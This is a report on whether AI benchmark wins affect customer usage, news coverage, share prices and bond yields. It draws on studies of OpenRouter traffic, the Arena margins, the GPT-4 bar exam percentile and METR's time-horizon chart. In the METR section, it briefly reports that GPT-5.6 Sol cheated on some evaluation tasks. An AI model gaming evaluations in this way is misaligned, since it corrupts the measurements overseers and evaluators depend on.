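People who trust benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that a score can be both a selling point and informative. In the coding and writing example, the developer chased the score and the customer still gained 4 points. To show that scores are mainly marketing, critics would need cases where scores keep rising but usefulness doesn't. On paid work, AI results have improved. For the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI output on freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that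 gain came from better software around the models, and Fable 5 still fell short on more than four in five projects.

Hong and colleagues also suggest a reason for the gap that doesn't involve gaming. A report that meets 65% or even 80% of an employer's requirements still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes. The employer saves little until the score gets close to 100%, so scores can rise for a long time before anyone hands over a task. Epoch AI has already reached that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch AI now partly automates that step and has dropped it from the test. Because mastered tasks are removed, the 65% average somewhat understates what the models can do.

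## The view that price, products and access matter more than scores

A buyer can trust the benchmark scores published at a model's launch and still choose the third-ranked model because it costs less, comes with software the company already uses, or has looser usage limits. If most customers buy this way, an AI company's value to investors also depends on more than its benchmark rank. The evidence for this view is what customers do after a launch.

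### What developers use

Much of that evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to hundreds of models through one connection. It publishes how much text each model handles, counted in tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses its daily figures from January to April 2025 to examine what happened when three new models came out.

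Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this view well. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for it, while Google charged $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a coding benchmark called Aider polyglot, Claude scored 60.4% and Gemini 72.9%. Developers on OpenRouter still used Claude more, and it was the most popular model in the two leading coding apps, Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths that benchmarks miss, or that its brand and its fit with coding tools keep users loyal. The comparison is a little unfair to Gemini, which had just come out and which OpenRouter first offered with a cap on use.

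The launch of Claude 3.7 also took few customers from rival companies. Developers moved to it from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's model hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not near the top of the benchmarks, soon overtook every model Fradkin compared it with and took no visible share from any of them. These are before-and-after comparisons, so a large app that joined OpenRouter in the same week as a launch could distort them. The OpenRouter data also leave out people who use ChatGPT directly and overrepresent programming and role-play.

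In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) extended the work to all of 2025 and added records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They graded models on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but half of all OpenRouter tokens went to models that scored about 0.44 or lower. Developers picked stronger models for programming (average score 0.51) than for translation (0.32). Users have little reason to pay for a better model when their current one already translates well enough.

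Fradkin found that a single app usually draws on several models. But on Azure, most firms used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several relied on one for over 90% of their use. These findings can both be true if each user of a coding app has a favorite model and the favorites differ. Azure also sold no Anthropic models in that period, so a firm that used GPT there and Claude elsewhere would appear to use only one model. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and Fradkin is also at Amazon, and both companies sell access to many models.

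### A crowded top of the ranking

First place means less when many models are close behind. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that between July 2024 and September 2026, the Arena leader's margin shrank by 53% over the tenth-ranked model, 61% over the twentieth and 66% over the fiftieth. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Part of the reason is that companies work to improve in categories where they trail. For every additional 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category such as coding, its next release gained about 4.8 more points in that category.

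Usage became less concentrated over much of the same period. Raman and colleagues measure this with the effective number of competitors, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Three companies with equal shares give 3, but shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.5. On OpenRouter, between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold.

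Rank still mattered, though. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70% of the tokens in Raman and colleagues' data. That is a wide band, since under the Arena formula the leader would win about 70% of votes against a model 150 points behind. This suggests that developers want a model near the top but don't care much which one. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the narrower margins caused the spread in usage, and more companies entering the market could produce both. OpenRouter's software also chooses the model for some requests, so part of the spread does not reflect customers' decisions.

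### What the last few points cost

When models have similar scores, price can determine which one a buyer chooses. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published the cost of running each model on its index, and the cost per task varied more than 13-fold among the ten highest scorers.

| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
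| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

GPT-6.1 Sol came within 4 points of the leader at about an eighth of the cost. Opus at a lower effort setting cost almost as much as Sol and scored 20 points lower.

Whether the top-scoring model is worth its price depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the index score were the percentage of tasks a model gets right. A thousand tasks would cost $10,040 with Opus and $1,270 with Sol, and Opus would get 30 to 40 more right. Each extra correct task would cost about $220 to $290. A law firm might pay that to avoid an error in a contract, but a shop answering routine customer emails would not.

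Opus 5.5, the overall leader, came first on only three of the index's nine tests, and five other models led the remaining six. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 46 overall but led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. A customer who needs a model for one kind of work could reasonably ignore the overall ranking.

The evidence that price matters more than scores is weaker than these costs suggest. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5–0.7% more use. But that comparison mixes good and bad models, and good ones cost more, which can hide the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. Among those companies, a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more use, although OpenRouter's software favors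 cheaper sellers, which produced some of the effect.

Price matters a great deal when customers choose between identical products and much less when the products differ. Demirer and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were about 87% cheaper than closed models with the same index score. Yet the open-weight share of tokens rose only from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, and fell back to 25% by December. Customers may have stayed with closed models because they distrusted the cheaper ones or wanted better support, or because the index missed a real difference in quality. The first two reasons support the view that products matter more than scores, and the last supports critics who doubt what the scores measure.

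### Limits on use

Customers can only use the best model if its maker has enough computers to run it. Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis for the investment research firm Sacra, describes how demand for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 overwhelmed the company. Service got worse, Anthropic tightened its usage limits, and developers moved back to OpenAI, which had just released GPT-5.5. OpenAI had arranged for new computing capacity and could now also sell its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

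The shortage at Anthropic arose because so many developers wanted Opus 4.6. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Some customers chose where to go next based on access, but they had come to Anthropic for a strong model.

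### Revenue beside rank

High benchmark ranks were apparently not enough to increase OpenAI's sales in the autumn of 2026. Its models placed second and third on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, and in November GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on Epoch AI's index and led on GDPx. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) takes these revenue figures from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites insiders who said that customers had not increased their spending.

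This is good evidence that ranking near the top does not guarantee growth, but it does little to show that scores don't matter, since nobody knows what OpenAI would have earned with weaker models. GPT-6.2 was also on sale for only part of the two months, and OpenAI told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

The reported reason for the slowdown also fits this view badly. The Journal partly attributed it to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Several early testers disliked the model, and one, who "genuinely hated" parts of it, recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Their complaints were about quality and had little to do with price or access, which is a reason to doubt that the scores captured what users care about.

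OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are harder to compare than their ranks. Annualized revenue extends income from a recent period to a full year, so OpenAI's $50 billion means roughly $4.2 billion in a month, and the company declined to tell Forlini how it does the calculation. In October, Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that an earlier figure of about $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic reported $81 billion as of 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Because the two companies count these sales differently, Anthropic's lead was much smaller than the gap between $50 billion and $81 billion implies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's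 growth had slowed, although its revenue for the quarter reached $17 billion.

### Which models buyers consider

Defenders of benchmarks reply that customers switch when a much better model appears. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of its traffic. They had accounted for about 30% in September, and in February none had been released. In programming, developers moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, almost as soon as each came out.

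Some of these gains last. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that use of open-weight models jumped after strong releases such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and stayed higher. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues think these early users stayed because the model was the first to handle a job they needed done. If so, a lead in ability can win customers who remain after the lead is gone. But a new model usually arrives with new scores, a new price and a burst of publicity, and usage data cannot separate their effects.

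In a 2024 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, businesses moving to a new model most often cited security (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%) as their reasons (quoted in Willison, 2024). Some had left GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became the best model available. In the firm's 2025 survey, performance had risen to 61%, while price had fallen to 36% and security to 22%, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. However, only 11% had changed provider in the previous year, while two thirds had switched to newer models. A company whose supplier falls slightly behind can often wait for the next version.

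"Performance" in such a survey may just as easily mean results from a buyer's own trial as a published score. The summary of a16z's *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (2025), a survey of technology chiefs at large companies, describes outside benchmarks such as Arena as a key filter in purchasing, which companies use alongside their own tests. a16z also found that 37% of companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year before, mainly because different models suited different jobs. TechRadar reported that when the firm repeated the survey in early 2026, the specific use again mattered most in choosing a model.

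A score can matter as a filter even if it never decides a purchase. A company that shortlists the top five models and then tests them on its own documents may buy the fifth because it is cheapest, but it will not try the eighth, however well that model would have done. Moving from ninth to fourth could therefore be worth far more to a developer than moving from second to first, although launch tables put more emphasis on reaching first place.

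Both survey firms invest in the market they describe. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its 2025 survey put Anthropic first among US businesses. According to The Decoder, a16z invests in OpenAI, and a16z found that 78% of large companies used OpenAI's models in production, against 44% for Anthropic's. The surveys covered different companies at different times, so both results could be right. The reasons buyers gave for their choices are less open to suspicion of bias than the market shares, but they are still what executives told an investor, with no purchasing records to check them against.

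## What benchmark wins do to news coverage

News outlets cover a major AI launch whether or not the model tops a benchmark. A win mainly changes what the stories are about, though a striking result can also attract reporters who would otherwise have ignored the launch. Reporters tend to report the score correctly but leave out what readers need to interpret it, such as the margin of error or the group of people a percentile compares the model to.

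### Studies of AI news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British news outlets for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford. Companies supplied more sources than any other group, and the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. These findings predate ChatGPT by several years, so they describe past coverage.

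Later studies mostly address other questions. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the harms mentioned. The model found at least one negative effect of AI in 16,312 articles, or 38%. Much AI news therefore goes beyond promotion, although an article can mention a harm and still repeat a company's claims. The sample includes only English-language articles that the researchers could download, which excluded many behind paywalls. They describe earlier research as mostly mapping the themes and tone of AI coverage.

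None of these studies counts benchmark claims separately. Nobody seems to have measured how often a top score gets a model into the news, or how many articles give the test conditions along with the score. Anyone measuring a score's effect on coverage would have to separate it from the effect of the rest of the launch. GPT-6 Astra would clearly have had coverage without its ARC-AGI-3 score, which one of the first reports left out. Stories that appear on a different day from the launch, or in outlets that seldom write about AI models, are better evidence of a score's own effect.

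Critics of AI coverage usually argue from examples. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, a September 2026 opinion piece for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender wrote that the media had spent the summer amplifying companies' boasts about hacking and mathematics, which looked weaker once experts checked them. Their complaint about reporters' reliance on companies fits the 2018 findings, but their mathematics example is less convincing since the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November.

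### A headline and its margin

On 16 November 2026, the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in a headline that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on Arena in its first week on the list. The article, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), was a weekly column by the technology outlet ITHome. In the opening paragraph, ITHome put Carbon's lead over an older Google model at 4 points and called the two tied because the gap was within the margin of error.

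| Model | Arena score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the lead is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so Carbon could be anywhere from 7 points behind Argon to 15 ahead. If the margins are 95% intervals and nothing else is known about the models, the chance that voters really prefer Carbon is about three in four, but the headline did not include any of this uncertainty.

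The headline's claim about Google was better supported. Argon led Meta's model by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so a Google model was very probably first, whether it was Carbon or Argon. An investor comparing companies would have missed little by reading only the headline, but a developer choosing between Carbon and Argon, which cost the same, would have formed a preference that the votes hardly supported.

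ITHome did not apply its own rule consistently. In the same column's website-building ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1838 ± 21 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1815 ± 12. The writer called this 23-point lead a clear advantage, although the margin of error on that lead was about 24 points. A week later, the next column, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), reported that the lead had shrunk to 5 points.

In that second column, Carbon was still first and its lead had grown to 7 points, but the headline went to another new Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, for entering in third place. Neon was 2 points ahead of Muse Wonder, with a margin of error of about 11. ITHome publishes the column every week, so the article would have appeared without Neon's result, but that result probably decided the headline. Being new seems to have mattered more than the size of the lead, though two issues of one column are limited evidence.

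### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In the first paragraph of its announcement, the company wrote that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI repeated the claim on its product page and in its technical report.

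GPT-4's bar exam result gave people outside the technology press a reason to write about a software release. Stanford Law School published an article entitled "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" (Boing Boing, 2024). Stanford was not a neutral observer, because its legal technology center, CodeX, had helped run the simulated exam with the company Casetext. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* described the statistic as having put the legal profession "on its heels". GPT-4 would have been major news anyway, but without the exam result there would have been far fewer articles about what it meant for lawyers.

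The claim was based on GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use. GPT-4 got 158 of the 200 points for multiple-choice questions and 140 of the 200 for essays. Converting 298 to a percentile requires knowing how other people scored, and the organization that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. OpenAI's technical report explains how the company calculated its percentiles for other exams but cites no source for this one.

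Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, looked for a source for the claim that GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile. He noticed that the researchers who ran the simulated exam had mentioned a 90th percentile in a footnote to an early draft, citing a chart "from a recent exam administration". A chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam does put a score of 300 at about the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score is about 264 in February and 282 in July, so GPT-4's score of 298 ranks much higher among February takers.

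Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups.

| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| July test takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez took the average score of first-time takers, 287.6, from official data and worked out the spread of scores from the share who pass. GPT-4 scored 10.4 points above that average. His result implies a standard deviation of about 34 points, so GPT-4 was 0.31 standard deviations above the average, which on a bell curve is higher than about 62% of first-time takers. The figure falls again among those who passed because the 62% includes everyone who failed. If the pass mark is 266, about 26 of every 100 first-time takers fail, so GPT-4 beats only 36 of the 74 who pass, or a little under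 half.

These estimates depend on the bell curve and a few other assumptions, and VnExpress reports that the researchers who ran the original exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. Even so, his estimates are all far below 90, and the figure comes near 90 only in comparison with a group made up mostly of people who had failed before. He doubted the essay score because trained bar examiners had not graded the essays, but he got the same multiple-choice score when he ran that section himself.

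Reporters covered the dispute in 2023, but a new round of stories appeared only after a journal published the paper on 30 March 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's launch. These included Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*. Fast Company Middle East pointed out that OpenAI may have inferred the top-10% figure itself. Tech Brew (2024) wrongly gave GPT-4's multiple-choice score as 297, when that half of the exam has a maximum of 200. Boing Boing's headline, that ChatGPT was "not that great" at the exam, understated the result, since GPT-4 passed comfortably, scoring 16 points above the July median. OpenAI was right that GPT-4 passed but wrong about how many people it beat, which was the claim that made the result sound extraordinary.

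### METR's chart of task lengths

The most widely shared chart of AI progress plots the time horizons that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR currently uses 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to do the tasks against the clock and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid human time and uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

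chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. σ is the logistic function that Ho and colleagues used for their capability scale. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and β is about 0.595. The formula gives an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task.

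METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, according to the log on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Five days later the British radio station Coast FM published *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a report about the chart itself, in which the tech world seemed to follow each update closely. This was not launch-day coverage, because METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model and publishes when it has a figure it can defend. The report is good evidence that a measurement can make news on its own, but weaker evidence about benchmark wins, because it focused on the trend rather than Anthropic's lead over a rival.

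The chart also reached people who do not follow AI launches. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that The New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It also reports that the chart helped start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. Investors cite the chart as a reason to buy into AI, according to a summary of the Bloomberg podcast episode *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (Weisenthal and Alloway, 2026). In the episode, METR's staff cautioned that the chart covers software and machine-learning work. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety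 Report.

### Common misreadings

Coast FM told its readers that AI was getting twice as good about every seven months. METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling, which is not the same as AI becoming twice as good. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

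A 12-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is for people, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People also mistake the horizon for the time an AI can work unattended, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the chart, introduces METR's work this way.

Others apply the result to all kinds of work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained in 2025 that social media posts were doing this although METR's researchers had made no such claim. A note by one of the chart's main authors (METR, 2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer than for software tasks. The chart's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that in the original 2025 data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half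 of the tasks. Those models are old now, but the criticism still applies to how people use the chart, because the messier tasks are closer to software engineers' daily work.

A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail half of the 12-hour jobs it attempted, but a manager might also take the figure to mean that the model can be trusted with them. METR publishes a separate horizon for 80% success, which is about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6.

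### Error bars and corrections

Headlines repeat the least certain part of the chart. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to the January note, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

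METR has also revised its figures. Its software had penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve a little too flat and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Two weeks later, Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, still gave the February figure of more than 14 hours. This matched METR's announcement that month, but anyone who relied on the article for the current estimate got an outdated one.

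Other reasonable choices change the figure just as much. METR (2026) recalculated the Opus 4.6 horizon using only its private tasks and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a handful of public tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the METR researcher suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

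The trend in METR's time horizons is much more reliable than the estimate for any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including from people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR currently estimates that the horizon has doubled about every four months since 2023. The evidence therefore supports news reports that AI was improving quickly on software tasks, but not reports that treated a 14-hour horizon as precise.

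### Where the measure stands now

By May 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for METR's time-horizon test to measure. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because only five of its tasks take people that long. In June METR could not give a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting the cheating as failure gave about 11 hours, leaving those runs out gave 71, and counting them as success gave more than 270. METR said it considered none of these figures robust, though a newspaper could have printed any of them as Sol's horizon.

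On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks, including work that depends on judgment. A day later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's old chart with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, task lengths extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's evidence counts mostly against people who extended the chart, since METR had warned that real work differs from its tasks.

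At least one article on the November update was more careful than the February coverage. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review, reflected both the gains and the weakness in judgment in its headline. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. The summary mentions only near its end that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models now rate "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

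## What benchmark wins do to share prices and bond yields

Markets move around AI launches, but nobody has shown how much of the movement is due to benchmark scores. Long-term US bond yields have tended to fall around releases of closed models, and shares whose prices usually move with AI use have tended to rise around releases by the leading developers. The one study that compared high-scoring releases with low-scoring ones found no meaningful difference. Some individual companies' shares have moved more sharply. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu gained about 30% in a day after each of two launches in 2026, though investors had other reasons to buy on both days.

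### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a price moved around a dated event beyond what it would normally have done. For a share, the usual calculation is:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market and α is its usual drift, both estimated from an earlier period. On 4 December 2026, for example, Zhipu's shares closed a little over 2% up while Hong Kong's main index, the Hang Seng, fell 1.17%, according to 东方财富网's *港股光通信、光模块、PCB走弱，科网股普跌* (2026). If Zhipu normally moved one for one with the index and had no drift, its abnormal return that day was a little over 3 percentage points.

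A market move on a single day is weak evidence, so researchers average the moves over many events and check how often randomly chosen dates give an average as large. Averaging cancels out unrelated news, but not anything that accompanies every event. This is the method's weak point for AI launches, because the scores, price, product and publicity arrive together, and an event study measures their combined effect. The usage data from OpenRouter have the same problem. To isolate the effect of the scores, a researcher would need launches that differ only in their scores, or scores published on a different day from everything else.

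The date is often unclear as well, because some outsiders try a model before its release and prices may move as soon as they talk about it. Researchers allow for this by measuring from days or weeks before the release, but a longer window also includes more unrelated news.

### Bond yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds, which have no direct link to any AI company. Investors who expect AI to make everyone much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. Investors who think AI may wipe out humanity also have little reason to save. Either belief should therefore raise the yield on long-term bonds, which is the annual return a buyer gets at today's price. When a bond's price rises, its yield falls.

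Andrews and Farboodi collected the dates of major releases in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

1. For each of 15 release dates, they calculated how far the yield had moved by each day of a window running from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after it.
2. They took the median change across the 15 dates.
3. They drew 15 random dates from the same two years and calculated the median again, and repeated this 5,000 times.
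4. They checked how often the random dates produced a median as extreme as the real one.

Yields fell around the releases, by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) on most of the bonds. For a 30-year bond that pays 4.25% and sells at face value, a 10-basis-point fall raises the price by about 1.7%. About 4% of the random draws gave a result as extreme for 30-year bonds, compared with 15% for 10-year bonds, so the evidence for the 10-year bonds is weak. The decline started two to five days before the release and lasted at least three weeks afterwards. Inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds showed the same pattern.

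This result surprised Andrews and Farboodi. They had expected unusually large moves in no consistent direction, since some releases should impress investors and others disappoint them, but the moves were of ordinary size and mostly went the same way. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors lowered their expectations of economic growth, or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. Disappointment with AI is probably not the reason, because predicted dates for an early form of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved closer around the same time, although predictions for a more demanding form did not clearly change.

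The conclusion assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news. GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023 came four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which also moved bond markets. Yields still fell when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, and when they adjusted for economic news. For 2024 alone, however, the effect was only marginally significant in the middle of the window and not significant by the end. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that something other than AI may have moved the yields.

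Andrews and Farboodi used scores only to choose which companies to study. They picked the five laboratories for being in the top ten on Chatbot Arena in June 2025. All the releases in the study therefore came from developers that users later rated highly, with no lower-ranked group for comparison.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, was struck by the size of the combined fall in yields. Fifteen releases at about 10 basis points each come to 1.5 percentage points, on bonds that yielded about 4.25% on average. It is hard to believe that AI launches lowered American interest rates by that much in two years. Almost all the models in the earlier study were closed, so he added the main open-weight releases, for a total of 47 between late 2022 and 2025. He also changed the calculation so that a day close to several releases could count towards each.

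| Releases | Change in the 30-year yield by 15 trading days after release |
|---|---|
| 24 closed models | down 13–18 basis points |
| 23 open-weight models | up 11–15 basis points |
| All 47 together | no clear change |

The gap between open and closed releases is the most reliable part of this result. The rise around open-weight releases is less certain, because in one version of the test most of it was within the range that random dates produce. Björkegren offers several explanations, including that open-weight models lead more firms to borrow and invest. He does not choose between them, but he doubts that technological progress itself explains the pattern, since open and closed models use much the same technology.

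He also tested whether scores mattered by splitting the releases at the median Arena score and, separately, by how far each model was from the leading score when it came out. Neither split produced a consistent difference in yields. This is notable because open-weight models tend to score lower, so a split by score also partly separates open models from closed ones. It should have picked up some of the difference between them even if scores had no effect.

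The test is still rough. Each half contains only about 23 releases, and the scores come from a single list dated August 2025, so investors saw different scores at earlier launches. Björkegren cautions that the ratings may not capture a model's economic importance. Government bonds are also an unlikely place to find the effect of a benchmark win, because whether Google or OpenAI is ahead makes little difference to American interest rates, though it matters a great deal to the companies' shareholders.

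### Shares that move with AI use

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied American shares. They used OpenRouter's records to build a weekly measure of growth in AI use, which combined tokens, spending and the number of users. They then estimated how closely each company's shares had followed that measure over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the market as a whole. Each week they sorted the companies by this sensitivity into five groups of about 680. They compared the most and least sensitive groups around 29 "frontier" releases, by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 releases by other developers.

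In the five trading days after a frontier release, the most sensitive group of shares outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7%. Adjusting for well-known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only marginally significant. The response to other developers' releases was weaker. Measured from five days before the release, the gap was about 3.5% for frontier releases and about 2% for the others. Part of the gain around frontier releases came before the launch, when the final scores were not yet public.

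Some of the 1.7% gap would have occurred anyway. The most sensitive group beat the least sensitive by 0.6% in an average week, about a third as much. When Borri and colleagues removed every week with a frontier release, the gap was still 0.34% a week.

These results provide little evidence about benchmark wins, because a model counts as "frontier" based on who released it, not how well it scored. A disappointing model from Meta would therefore be included, while a record-setting one from Moonshot AI would be left out. The sensitive companies also aren't mainly AI developers. The most sensitive company in the S&P 500 was AppLovin, which sells advertising software to makers of mobile apps, and the chip designer AMD was among those that tended to move the opposite way. The study shows that investors revise their views of many companies when an important developer releases a model, but it can't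 show what a developer gains by coming first on a benchmark.

### Zhipu's shares

A developer's gains are easier to see at a listed company that does little besides make models, but there were few of these for most of 2026. Google earns most of its money from other things, and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January and was the world's first developer of large language models to go public, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI’s Shares Sink on Plan to Raise USD5 Billion From Private Placement* (2026). *智谱股价大跌28.49%，市值蒸发1775亿* (孙, 2026) reports that the company had 724 million yuan of revenue in 2025 and lost about 4.7 billion yuan. Its share price therefore depended almost entirely on investors' expectations, so news about its models should have had an unusually large effect.

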